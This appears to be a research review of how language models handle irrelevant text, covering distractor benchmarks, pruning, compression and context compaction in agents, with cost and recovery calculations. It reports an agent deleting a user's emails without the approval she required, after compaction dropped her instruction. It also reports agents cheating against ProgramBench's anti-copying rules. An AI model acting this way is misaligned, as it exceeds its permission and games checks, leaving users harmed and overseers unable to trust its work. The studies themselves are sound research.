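1. **Problems.** Each base problem has a clean version and versions with an unrelated sentence, an on-topic but plainly irrelevant clause, and a clause whose relevance is debatable. People solve all the versions too, which shows where readers really disagree. Another version uses the numbers from the on-topic clause in a neutral description, as Qu and Gomes did.
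2. **Prompts.** One has no added instruction, one has Shi and colleagues' sentence about ignoring irrelevant information, and one has general advice of the same length, such as to read the problem carefully. Separate prompts add an exemplar whose distractor is either similar to the test distractor or different from it.
3. **Models.** Open models are the best choice, because their developers can't change or withdraw copies that researchers already have. They should range from 2023 to the present, and any that can reason at length should run with that mode on and off.
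4. **Runs.** Every model answers each prompt several times, since a single answer may be lucky.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, show how to analyse such data by re-examining the Apple study's other main claim, that accuracy falls when only the names and numbers change. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, and they estimate uncertainty by resampling whole templates, because 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent tests. Only 8 of 20 open models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. For five of those eight, the change was not significant with any of four reworded prompts, so a result from one prompt format may not hold for another. They did not test GSM-NoOp.

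For an instruction, the same approach could use

log-odds of a correct answer = problem's baseline + distractor effect + instruction effect + extra effect of the instruction when a distractor is present

The last term measures protection against distractors, and the instruction effect before it captures general improvement.

The test would need many base problems. Suppose the instruction corrects 7 percent of a model's answers on distracted problems but makes 3 percent wrong that were right, a net gain of 4 points. Detecting that gain with 80 percent probability would take nearly 500 independent problems. Repeated runs reduce the noise in each problem's result, but they can't make up for having only 56 or 100 problems.

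The competing explanations predict different results. If stronger models need less help, the benefit of prompting should shrink with each generation, because distractors would do less harm even without the instruction. If the kind of distractor matters most, the benefit should vary more between versions of a problem than between models. If exemplars help because they resemble the problem, only those with a similar distractor should help. If the instruction helps mainly on clauses whose relevance people also disagree about, it is probably clarifying the question rather than making the model less distractible.

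## When a remedy discards something the answer needs

A filter that deletes the wrong sentence may leave the model unable to find the right answer, whereas a failed instruction to ignore irrelevant text still leaves it with the whole problem. People who favour filtering think such deletions are too rare to outweigh the benefit. Most distractor benchmarks can't test this claim because the text they add is never needed for the answer.

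Yang and colleagues (GSM-DC), Jiang and colleagues (GSMIR) and Wang and colleagues (*Adaptive Distraction*) all took care that the text they added left the answers unchanged. This keeps the answer key correct, but it also means that any method that drops whatever looks out of place earns full marks. A filter that deleted every sentence about a neighbour would do well on much of GSM-IC but fail on a problem that asks what two neighbours spend together.

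Filtering by similarity carries the same risk. Wu and colleagues use similarity only to flag facts for the main model to evaluate, but a filter that deleted text based on similarity alone would also remove needed facts with unusual wording.

### Weighing the two errors

A filter can err by keeping a distractor or by deleting a fact that the answer needs. The second error is easy to underestimate because most problems need several facts. If a filter has an independent 3 percent chance of deleting each needed sentence, it will keep all of them in only 83 percent of problems that need six sentences (0.97^6) and 54 percent of problems that need twenty.

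Suppose a model solves 90 percent of problems without a distractor and 70 percent of those with one, and a filter removes the distractor four times out of five. Every problem has six necessary sentences and can't be solved if the filter removes any of them. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Needed sentences wrongly deleted | Distracted problems | Clean problems |
|---|---|---|
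| No filter | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| 0% | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 81.0 | 84.7 |
| 3% | 71.6 | 75.0 |

With an error rate of 1 percent, the filter raises overall accuracy only if at least a third of inputs contain a distractor. That threshold rises to about 90 percent of inputs when the error rate is 3 percent. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because real filters probably make their mistakes in clusters, which leaves more problems intact, and because a model can sometimes guess a missing fact.

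Strong models have less to gain from a filter. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found that irrelevant text before benchmark questions hardly changed the overall accuracy of state-of-the-art models. If distractors lower such a model's accuracy only from 90 to 88 percent, even a filter that catches all of them gives no net gain if it also deletes 0.4 percent of needed sentences. But the irrelevant text did change some individual answers, from right to wrong and from wrong to right, even when it consisted of pseudo-words. Filtering might therefore make answers more consistent without raising average accuracy.

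### Pruning retrieved passages

Some of the most detailed measurements come from retrieval, where engineers prune passages to save computation as well as to remove distractors. *Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to do this. The model reads the question and a passage together and estimates the probability that each token belongs in the shortened text. A program then keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens pass a threshold. The training labels came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered questions using numbered sentences and cited the ones it used.

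The table compares Provence with three other pruners at settings that removed roughly three quarters of the text. It shows Llama-2-7B's accuracy in percent, with the share of text removed in parentheses. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and SyllabusQA questions are about the practical details of university courses.

| Method | PopQA | HotpotQA | SyllabusQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 57.8 | 57.0 | 52.9 |
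| Provence | 59.5 (76) | 56.0 (82) | 51.0 (77) |
| DSLR, scores each sentence separately | 57.9 (76) | 52.9 (76) | 40.7 (78) |
| RECOMP, keeps one sentence per passage | 52.3 (75) | 50.1 (76) | 39.1 (71) |
| LLMLingua2, drops words without seeing the question | 42.9 (75) | 47.1 (74) | 37.4 (73) |

Provence gained 1.7 points on PopQA and lost one or two points on the other datasets. While the version in the table also ranks passages, a version that only prunes lost 5.1 points on SyllabusQA, and the other pruners lost 12 or more. A syllabus may have less text that can be removed safely, because a deadline or an exception often appears only once.

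DSLR's losses show the danger of judging sentences in isolation. One of Chirkova and colleagues' test questions asks which library the experiments used, and the passage answers it in two sentences: "Experiments were conducted using a library. Its name is Bergen." The second sentence contains the answer but mentions neither experiments nor libraries. When Chirkova and colleagues planted answers like this in Wikipedia passages, Provence usually kept them, but it did worse with answers at the very start or end of a passage, where its training data had few relevant sentences.

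Planting a sentence that plainly answers the question lets researchers count wrongful deletions directly, though such a sentence is easier to recognise than most. The accuracy figures in the table show only the net result. With a gain of 1.7 points, pruning could have corrected 2 percent of answers and made 0.3 percent wrong, or corrected 10 percent and made 8.3 percent wrong.

### Squeezing text to a fixed length

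Compression usually aims for a set length, regardless of how much of the text is relevant. In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) used LLMLingua, an earlier relative of LLMLingua2, with a budget of 350 tokens. On HotpotQA, compression discarded nearly everything useful to Mistral-7B, which answered 66.4 percent of questions with the full documents, 30.6 percent with the compressed ones and 27.6 percent with no documents.

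With only the relevant paragraphs supplied, accuracy was 77.2 percent before compression and 69.6 percent after it. Removing all the irrelevant paragraphs and nothing else raised accuracy by 10.8 points here, while compressing everything lowered it by 35.8. On TriviaQA, where the answers depend less on details, compression lowered accuracy by only 4.6 points.

Zahn and Chana argue in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) that summaries lose exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions first, because they favour general patterns. A summary may include the finding that a drug works against several related enzymes but leave out the measurements showing how much its strength varies. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) describes a prompt meant to prevent this in financial analysis. The length limit stays the same, but the model must keep the comparison, caveat or qualifier that a reader needs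 to interpret each point.

### Instructions that disappear from summaries

The same problem occurs in long sessions with software agents. When the text approaches the model's limit, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The size of her inbox triggered compaction, and the agent started deleting emails. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

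Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduced the failure with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. By their counts, the summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the total from 30 sessions to 13, so the agent sometimes failed to follow the instruction even when it was present.

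In larger tests they planted instructions in contexts of about 100,000 tokens. The summarisers and simpler shortening methods kept 17 percent of the instructions on average. They kept a much larger share in short contexts, reaching about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens in one type of session.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher figure for real coding sessions, where summaries kept 81 percent of 269 user requirements. The kind of requirement explains some of the difference. Summaries lost only 6.2 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. The two studies also used different models and software.

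Benchmark scores can miss these losses entirely. In ProgramBench, an agent must recreate a program under three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth dropped 1.93. Yet the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on how early compaction began, since an agent can finish the program without remembering the rules. (The lost rules don't explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.)

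Answers can also change in ways that quality ratings don't reflect. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), compressing the conversation history shrank the average satisfaction gap from 0.49 points to 0.01, but almost a third of the answers still differed materially from those given with the full history.

### Odd details that change the answer

Some tests alter one condition of a familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) changes the classic rabbit-breeding puzzle by making the first pair permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model decided this was too trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and gave the usual growing sequence. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), similar changes often cut the scores of the best models of early 2025 by more than 60 percent, and long reasoning did not help. Neither test involved a filter, but a model that dismisses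 a condition while solving a problem would probably also delete it when asked to clean up the text.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built a more careful test of this kind. It has 100 pairs of everyday choices that differ by a few words at most, and the difference reverses the action that people prefer. For example, somebody asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away should drive if the car needs washing, but can walk if they only want a gift card. For each model, the researchers calculate

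selectivity = share of answers that obey the constraint when it applies − share that obey it when it doesn't

A model that always says "drive" or always says "walk" scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the constraint 100 percent of the time when it applied, but also 18 percent of the time when it didn't. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 92 and 31 percent. All ten models obeyed a constraint that didn't apply more often than they missed one that did, so a test containing only real constraints would have overrated them all. Distractor benchmarks have the opposite bias, because they contain only text that a model should ignore.

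The pairs also show errors that a test using only real constraints would miss. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first left its accuracy on real constraints unchanged but made it obey absent ones 5 points more often. Only one of twelve planned comparisons between a prompt and no prompt showed a reliable gain in selectivity, and that gain was small. None of the prompts told the model to ignore irrelevant text, so it remains unknown whether such an instruction makes models miss real constraints.

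In another part of the test, Li and colleagues took problems where the constraint applied and added either a clause that stated it ("the couch is far too heavy to carry") or an irrelevant clause of similar length ("the couch has a light gray fabric cover"). For models that had been missing the constraint, stating it helped by up to 16 points more than adding the irrelevant clause, which had almost no effect. A good filter has to keep the clause about weight and can drop the one about fabric, even though both describe the couch.

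### Training a model to ignore text

Models that resist distractors can also become worse at using relevant text. In Amiraz and colleagues' experiment, training on hard passages helped most when no passage contained the answer and hurt accuracy when one did.

Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, looked for this trade-off in seven methods and eleven models. They measured how often a model followed a relevant passage, and how often an irrelevant one left its answer unchanged. On Natural Questions, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 74.2 percent on the first measure and 46.3 percent on the second. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that used separate calls to judge relevance and check its answer scored 59.1 and 73.3 percent. The difference in model size could also have contributed to these results. But averaged over models, gains on one type of passage roughly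 cancelled losses on another in both of the more realistic datasets. The second measure is also flawed because it counts a wrong answer as a success if the irrelevant passage didn't change it.

This trade-off may be avoidable. In *Learning When Not to Listen*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2026) train a model on each text alongside a copy with only the distant part corrupted. The training penalises differences between the model's predictions for the two versions, but only where the nearby text is enough to make the prediction. The model can therefore learn to ignore distant text where it isn't needed and still use it elsewhere. The method improved results on RULER, a set of long-context tests, for five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Many of those tests require finding a distant fact, so the gain suggests that the models had not simply learned to ignore all distant text.

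### The case for filtering anyway

One reply to these worries is that stronger models select and copy text more accurately. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of ProgramBench's three rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Pruners like Provence avoid copying errors because they only delete text. But selecting is harder than copying. In *LongProc* (2025), GPT-4o scored 78.1 when extracting every item from a web page, such as all the films, but 52.8 when extracting only those that met a condition. Today's models are better at this, but GPT-5.4-mini still kept from 7 to 98 percent of the instructions that Wang and colleagues planted, depending on the type of session.

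Defenders can also point out that people can inspect what a filter deletes but can't see what a retrained model has learned to ignore. The prompt that *Adaptive Distraction* uses to check added text could be adapted to check whether the deleted text would change the answer. But the checker might miss the same things as the filter, and inspection only helps if a person looks. Yue's agent had a summary in ordinary English, but nobody read it before the agent acted.

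A third defence is that the model can return to the original if its answer fails a check. This should work when the deletion leaves a problem unsolvable, as when the number of jelly beans that fill Grandpa up went missing, but it won't work when the remaining text still makes sense. If a filter deletes Lucy's $4 withdrawal, her balance becomes 65 + 15 = $80, and nothing looks wrong. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it. On PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers, this didn't raise the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 38 to about 24 percent. An agent has little reason to search the file unless something seems to be missing.

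Keeping the original text in the prompt throughout avoids this problem but brings back the distractors. This lowered accuracy in the System 2 Attention quiz and made the model write more in Struppek and colleagues' mathematics test.

As a compromise, Wang and colleagues protect only the text most at risk. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the software attaches to the summary. The list held 90 to 95 percent of the planted instructions, and attaching it raised the rate at which models followed them from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. But every planted instruction still applied during the test, so the results don't show how well the method works when the user has withdrawn an instruction. The method would also help little with a word problem, where the distractor and the needed facts arrive in the same message.

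### A test with both kinds of text

Researchers could test whether a filter is safe by using pairs of problems in which nearly the same sentence is irrelevant in one version and necessary in the other. In Lucy's problem, "Her mother's monthly rent is $10" leaves the balance at $76. If the sentence instead says that Lucy has just paid her mother's $10 rent from the account, the balance is $66, which was the wrong answer to the first version. A filter that removes anything about the mother would leave the model with enough information to solve the first version but not the second.

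1. **Check the pairs.** Several people solve both versions, and the researchers drop any pair on which they disagree.
2. **Run three conditions.** The model answers every problem without a filter, with the filter, and with only the irrelevant text removed by hand. The last condition shows which errors would remain even with perfect filtering.
3. **Record every deletion.** The results give the share of distractors kept and the share of needed sentences deleted, as well as the number of answers that the filter corrected and the number it broke.
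4. **Score the pairs.** A pair counts as solved only if both answers are right.

Each version needs its own answer key. When Li and colleagues gave a model grader the same notes for both versions, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to the versions without the constraint as wrong.

The test should also vary the amount of irrelevant text. *NeoQA* (2025) pairs the same questions with sufficient and insufficient evidence, and adds between 0 and 80 irrelevant news articles. Most of the drop in performance came with the first 20. Running a filter on such a set would show whether it deletes more evidence as the input grows, and whether the model abstains once the evidence is gone.

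A small test can't show that a filter is safe. If the filter deletes none of 300 needed sentences, its true rate of deleting them could still be as high as 1 percent, which would damage about 6 percent of six-sentence problems. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 needed sentences, and more if mistakes cluster in certain problems.

The choice then depends on the inputs that the system will receive:

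net benefit = share of inputs with distractors × accuracy gained on them − share without × accuracy lost on them

Researchers can calculate this at several thresholds and pick the best. The formula weights all errors equally, so a filter that might delete an instruction such as Yue's needs a much stricter threshold than one that only prunes search results for a quiz.

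## What each remedy recovers and what it costs

Adding a sentence to the prompt takes almost no effort or computation, but it tends to recover little of the accuracy lost to distractors. Voting, filtering and training can recover far more. They also require more computation or access to the model, and some of them lower accuracy on inputs that had nothing wrong with them. The dispute is about when the larger recovery justifies these drawbacks.

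### Recovery calculated from published results

Few studies report recovery, but it can be calculated from the accuracies they publish by dividing the points regained by the points lost. With chain-of-thought prompting on GSM-IC, code-davinci-002 scored 95.0 percent on clean problems and 72.4 percent with distracting text added. The instruction to ignore irrelevant information raised the second figure to 77.8 percent, so recovery was (77.8 − 72.4) ÷ (95.0 − 72.4) = 5.4 ÷ 22.6, or 24 percent. The table shows each calculation in the same way. The years are those of the studies, and losses in clean-input accuracy are in percentage points.

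| Method | Model and year | Task | Recovery | Clean-input cost | Extra computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' instruction | code-davinci-002, 2023 | GSM-IC | 5.4 ÷ 22.6 = 24% | 1.5 on GSM8K, none on SVAMP | A sentence or two of input | Prompt |
| Shi and colleagues' exemplar with a distractor | code-davinci-002, 2023 | GSM-IC | 4.4 ÷ 22.6 = 19% | 1.0 on GSM8K, none on SVAMP | A few words of input | Prompt |
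| Shi and colleagues' vote over 20 samples | code-davinci-002, 2023 | GSM-IC | 15.7 ÷ 22.6 = 69% | None (gain of 1.0) | 20 times the output | Prompt |
| Weston and Sukhbaatar's instruction | LLaMA-2-70B-chat, 2023 | Quiz with opinions | 8.9 ÷ 19.2 = 46% | Not measured | A sentence of input | Prompt |
| Weston and Sukhbaatar's System 2 Attention | LLaMA-2-70B-chat, 2023 | Quiz with opinions | 17.5 ÷ 19.2 = 91% | 4.5 in a later test | A call that copies the text it keeps | Prompt |
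| Song and Tavanapong's Noise Reduction | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2024 | School problems | 10.3 ÷ 14.4 = 72% | 2.2 | A call that lists irrelevant sentences | Prompt |
| Jiang and colleagues' filter | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2024 | GSMIR | 24.7 ÷ 29.1 = 85% | Not measured | Two calls and ten exemplars | Prompt |
| Leviathan and colleagues' repetition | Seven models, 2025 | Ordinary benchmarks | Not tested | None (gains in 47 of 70 tests) | Twice the input | Prompt |
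| Yang and colleagues' training on hard distractors | LLaMA-3.2-1B, 2025 | GSM-DC, familiar lengths | 42.0 ÷ 46.0 = 91% | None (gain of 0.3) | One-off training | Weights |
| Al Nazi and colleagues' trained graph writer | Gemma-3-12B, 2026 | MSVAMP in Bangla | 18.1 ÷ 23.6 = 77% | None (gain of 6.5) | One-off training, then shorter answers | Weights |
| Lee and colleagues' two rewards | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 2026 | NoisyBench, hard negatives | 15.7 ÷ 21.7 = 72% | None reported | One-off training | Weights |
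| Liu and Chu's disabled heads | Six models, 2026 | Factual questions | 3.8 ÷ 16.8 = 23% | 2.3 | One-off search for the heads | Weights |

The later test of System 2 Attention, by Yu and colleagues, had only 50 questions without an opinion. The NoisyBench row uses ordinary averages, whereas Lee and colleagues publish harmonic means, which give 74 percent.

### Why the rows don't form a ranking

A method's place in the table depends heavily on the test. System 2 Attention recovered 91 percent of the loss on quiz questions but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 9 points on DI-GSM. Lee and colleagues' rewards recovered 72 percent with hard negatives and 74 percent with random documents, but only 15 percent with random chats. On GSM-IC, voting recovered 69 percent with a chain of thought, 96 percent with least-to-most prompting and 235 percent when the prompt had no exemplar.

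Some of that variation comes from the size of the original loss. On GSM-DC problems longer than those in training, distractors lowered the clean-trained model's score by only 3.9 points, because it solved few of these problems even without them. Training on hard distractors raised the score by 5.4 points, a recovery of 139 percent. On problems of lengths seen in training, the same training raised the score by 42 points, but recovery was lower.

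Similar recovery rates can also bring users very different benefits. On GSM-IC, the instruction recovered 2.9 of the 11.6 points that text-davinci-003 had lost under chain-of-thought prompting. That is 25 percent, about the same share as for code-davinci-002, but about half as many points.

Averaged over NoisyBench's eleven datasets, the prompt for searching long texts appears to recover 29 percent of the small DeepSeek model's loss from hard negatives. All of that gain comes from two datasets, which test for self-awareness and a survival instinct. The prompt raised both scores above their level without distractors, but slightly lowered the average score on the other nine. The table shows recovery with and without those two datasets.

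| Remedy for the small DeepSeek model | All eleven datasets (%) | Without the two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 29 | −1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36 | 9 |
| Reward for correct answers | 60 | 44 |
| Both rewards | 72 | 54 |

The order of the four remedies stays the same, which is more useful to know than any single percentage. Only comparisons like this one, which use the same model and problems, are very informative. In such comparisons, voting did better than the instruction on GSM-IC, and System 2 Attention did better than an instruction on the quiz. No comparable experiment tests filtering against training, so the two figures of 91 percent don't show that the two methods work equally well.

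### The computation for one problem

Suppose a problem has 800 input tokens and the model's answer has 200 output tokens. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the last column of the next table is based on a price five times as high for output. Actual prices vary.

| Remedy | Input tokens | Output tokens | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Instruction of 20 tokens | 820 | 200 | 1.0 |
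| Four exemplars of 150 tokens | 1,400 | 200 | 1.3 |
| Whole prompt repeated | 1,600 | 200 | 1.4 |
| Rewrite that keeps 100 tokens | 1,000 | 300 | 1.4 |
| Rewrite that keeps 600 tokens | 1,500 | 800 | 3.1 |
| Vote over 20 samples, prompt read once | 800 | 4,000 | 11.6 |
| Vote over 20 samples, prompt read 20 times | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20.0 |
| Model trained on distractors | 800 | 200 | 1.0, plus training |

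The estimates for the rewrites assume 100 tokens of instructions for the first call. If the rewrite keeps k tokens, the first call reads 900 tokens and writes k, and the second reads k and writes 200. The price therefore depends mostly on how much relevant text the model has to copy. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest writing only the parts to leave out, which would lower the price. If 200 of the prompt's 800 tokens are irrelevant, the two calls together write 400 tokens instead of 800, and the relative price falls from 3.1 to 1.9.

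Filtering adds a much smaller share to the price when a model reasons at length. If the answer takes 5,000 tokens instead of 200, a rewrite that keeps 600 tokens raises the price by 14 percent, while a vote over 20 samples still costs about 19 times as much. Filtering may also lower the total price. Lee and colleagues found that distractors similar to the question made reasoning longer, and Struppek and colleagues' lists of facts saved more in reasoning than they cost to write.

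Delay is separate from price. The 20 samples in a vote can run in parallel, so with enough hardware the user waits hardly longer than for one sample. A rewrite has to finish before the answer can start, and in the example with 600 tokens kept, the model writes four times as much text in sequence.

Repetition adds little delay on short prompts. Leviathan and colleagues measured response times through the developers' own services in early 2025, where network delays and other users' traffic could have affected the results. They warn that repetition may be impossible for very long prompts. They also suggest, but did not test, discarding the first copy from memory once the model has processed the second, so that generating the answer would take no more computation than usual.

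Training requires its extra computation up front. Yang and colleagues trained their models on 30,000 solved problems fifty times each, or 1.5 million in all. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it, so this took about as much computation as reading 4.5 million problems. If those problems also had 1,000 tokens each, training would use less computation than voting after about 1.2 million questions. But fifty passes is unusually many, and Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned on only 800 questions. For most teams, getting access to the weights and collecting suitable training problems are probably bigger obstacles than computation.

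### When a remedy pays

A remedy that gains g points on distracted inputs and loses c points on clean ones can raise or lower overall accuracy, depending on the share p of inputs that contain a distractor. It helps if

p × g > (1 − p) × c

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (g + c) > c, so the remedy pays when

p > c ÷ (g + c)

In GSM-DC, for example, training on light distractors raised accuracy on problems with distractors from 35.9 to 64.8 percent but lowered accuracy on clean problems from 82.0 to 67.3 percent. With g = 28.9 and c = 14.6, the break-even share is 14.6 ÷ 43.5, or 34 percent, so anyone who expects distractors in a fifth of inputs would do better with the model trained on clean problems. Training on a mixture of levels had a break-even share of 9 percent, and training on hard distractors had none, because it didn't lower accuracy on clean problems.

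The break-even share for Noise Reduction, based on the figures in the first table, is 2.2 ÷ (10.3 + 2.2), or 18 percent. For System 2 Attention, based on Yu and colleagues' results, it is 4.5 ÷ (24.4 + 4.5), or 16 percent. The second figure is very uncertain because the 4.5-point loss was measured on so few questions. If the true loss were 1 point, the break-even share would be 4 percent, and if it were 10 points, 29 percent.

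The instruction on GSM-IC is easy to add but not necessarily worth adding. If it really lowers accuracy on clean problems by 1.5 points, as on GSM8K, it breaks even only when 22 percent of inputs contain distractors. On SVAMP, clean accuracy rose, so the threshold there would be zero. A 1.5-point difference could be chance, so it makes sense to measure c on the inputs the system receives.

The rule covers accuracy but not computation. In the worked problem, voting adds 3,800 output tokens per question. If every question has a distractor like those in GSM-IC, voting gains 15.7 points, so each additional correct answer takes about 24,000 extra output tokens. If only a fifth of the questions have one, the average gain is 0.2 × 15.7 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 3.9 points, and each additional correct answer takes about 96,000. That much computation might be justified for a medical question but not for a quiz.

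One way to lower both costs is to run the expensive remedy only when a cheap check finds something suspicious. If the check catches a share h of distracted inputs and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones, the threshold becomes

p > f × c ÷ (h × g + f × c)

With Yu and colleagues' figures of h = 80 percent and f = 10 percent, the break-even share falls from 16 percent to about 2 percent. This is probably too optimistic, because the clean inputs that a check flags are likely to be those with an odd but necessary detail, and a filter is most likely to damage those inputs.

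### Combining remedies

If two remedies correct unrelated errors, the second should recover its usual share of what the first leaves. Two remedies that recover 20 percent each would then recover 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 percent together. Shi and colleagues' results for the instruction and the exemplar with a distractor can be compared with this prediction. All figures are percentages.

| Prompt style | Instruction alone | Exemplar alone | Predicted for both | Actual for both |
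|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24 | 19 | 39 | 25 |
| Least-to-most | 19 | 19 | 35 | 32 |
| Program | 8 | 27 | 33 | 31 |

The two remedies overlap almost completely with a chain of thought, but come close to the prediction in the other prompting styles. The gap of 3 percentage points for least-to-most prompting amounts to less than half a point of accuracy, well within the noise of a test with 100 base problems. It therefore makes sense to try both remedies, although both combinations recover less than a third of the loss.

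The strongest combination in those experiments was least-to-most prompting with a vote over 20 samples, which reached 93.4 percent. Compared with a single chain-of-thought answer, that recovers 21.0 of the 22.6 lost points, or 93 percent. Shi and colleagues did not publish results for voting combined with the instruction or with the distractor exemplar. Those results would be useful because distractors can lead many samples to the same wrong answer, and an instruction that made the model use the irrelevant number less often might let the correct answer win some of those votes.

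In GSM-DC, adding search guided by a step scorer to the model trained on hard distractors raised recovery on familiar lengths from 91 to 95 percent. Search helped most after training on medium distractors, adding 4.3 points on familiar lengths and 6.3 on longer problems. It added only 0.5 and 2.6 points to the model trained without distractors, so search was more useful here when combined with distractor training.

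Combinations can also lower performance, as when giving models tools reduced their scores on NoisyBench's noisy problems. Lee and colleagues observed that misleading text led the models to call the tools repeatedly, and each call added more irrelevant text to the context.

### Keeping an agent's context clean

An agent has this problem even when its user writes a clean request, because the files it opens and the results of its searches stay in the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes attention as a limited budget and advises developers to find the smallest set of useful tokens that will do the job. An agent can keep only file names and web links in context, and load the contents when it needs them. It can also hand a search to a second agent, which might read tens of thousands of tokens but return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

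Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, compares three other tools that Anthropic offers:

- **Clearing** replaces old tool results, such as the text of a file, with a short placeholder. It keeps the record of the call, so the agent can see what it once read and fetch it again.
- **Compaction** replaces the whole conversation with a summary.
- **Memory** lets the agent write notes to files that later sessions can read.

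In the main example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read and compared eight invented review articles about organisms used in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. Without any of the tools, its context grew to 335,000 tokens, 96 percent of which was article text. With compaction, a 2,800-token summary replaced everything the agent had read, and the context ended at 5,800 tokens.

The saving in computation is smaller than those figures suggest. Across all calls, the run without tools read about 1.0 million input tokens and the run with compaction about 350,000. But the second total seems to leave out the call that wrote the summary, which must have read about 330,000 tokens because the agent had opened all eight articles by then. Including that call, compaction cut the input by roughly a third. The saving would grow in a longer session, since each further call would read the short context instead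 of the long one.

The summary also lost details. A check for six facts found all three main ones but none of the three values from the articles' appendix tables. The three matches are weak evidence that the summary kept the main facts, because the check only looked for a word or number anywhere in the summary. For the question about the shortest-lived vertebrate, the word was "killifish", which would appear anyway in the summary's list of articles to read.

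Using all three tools also kept the context small, at about 13,700 tokens by the end, but that run took 13 turns, compared with 7 for compaction alone and 5 with no tools. Some of the extra turns went into writing notes, which can save work later. In a separate test, an agent with notes from an earlier session opened four of the eight articles, while an agent without them opened all eight. These are single runs that measure context size, so they don't show whether the finished comparison was any better.

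Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29 percent on the company's own set of search tasks, and that adding memory raised the improvement to 39 percent. In a web search test of 100 turns, clearing cut token use by 84 percent. These figures can't go in the recovery table because the announcement doesn't give the scores behind them or a score for the same tasks without the clutter. Also, without clearing, some agents in the 100-turn test would have failed because they ran out of context window space. Preventing those failures would improve results even if the old text had never distracted the model.

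Anthropic advises developers to write a compaction prompt that first captures everything relevant, and only then to make it drop what is superfluous. This order follows the logic of the break-even rule because it reduces the loss on clean inputs before pursuing the gain. The company calls clearing one of the safest methods, which is plausible for files that the agent can reopen. Clearing suits the result of a one-time upload much less well, and there He recommends compaction instead. He also advises against compaction in sessions that fit comfortably in the context window, and against clearing when an agent has to compare passages side by side.

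Anthropic's *Context editing*, the documentation for clearing, states that irrelevant content degrades a model's focus, so the company presents the feature as a way to improve answers as well as save money. OpenAI describes its version of compaction as a way to balance quality, cost and delay. Once the token count passes a threshold the developer sets, OpenAI's server automatically compacts the conversation and returns an encrypted result. The developer can't read that result to check whether an instruction survived, so this method loses one of the advantages of filtering over training.
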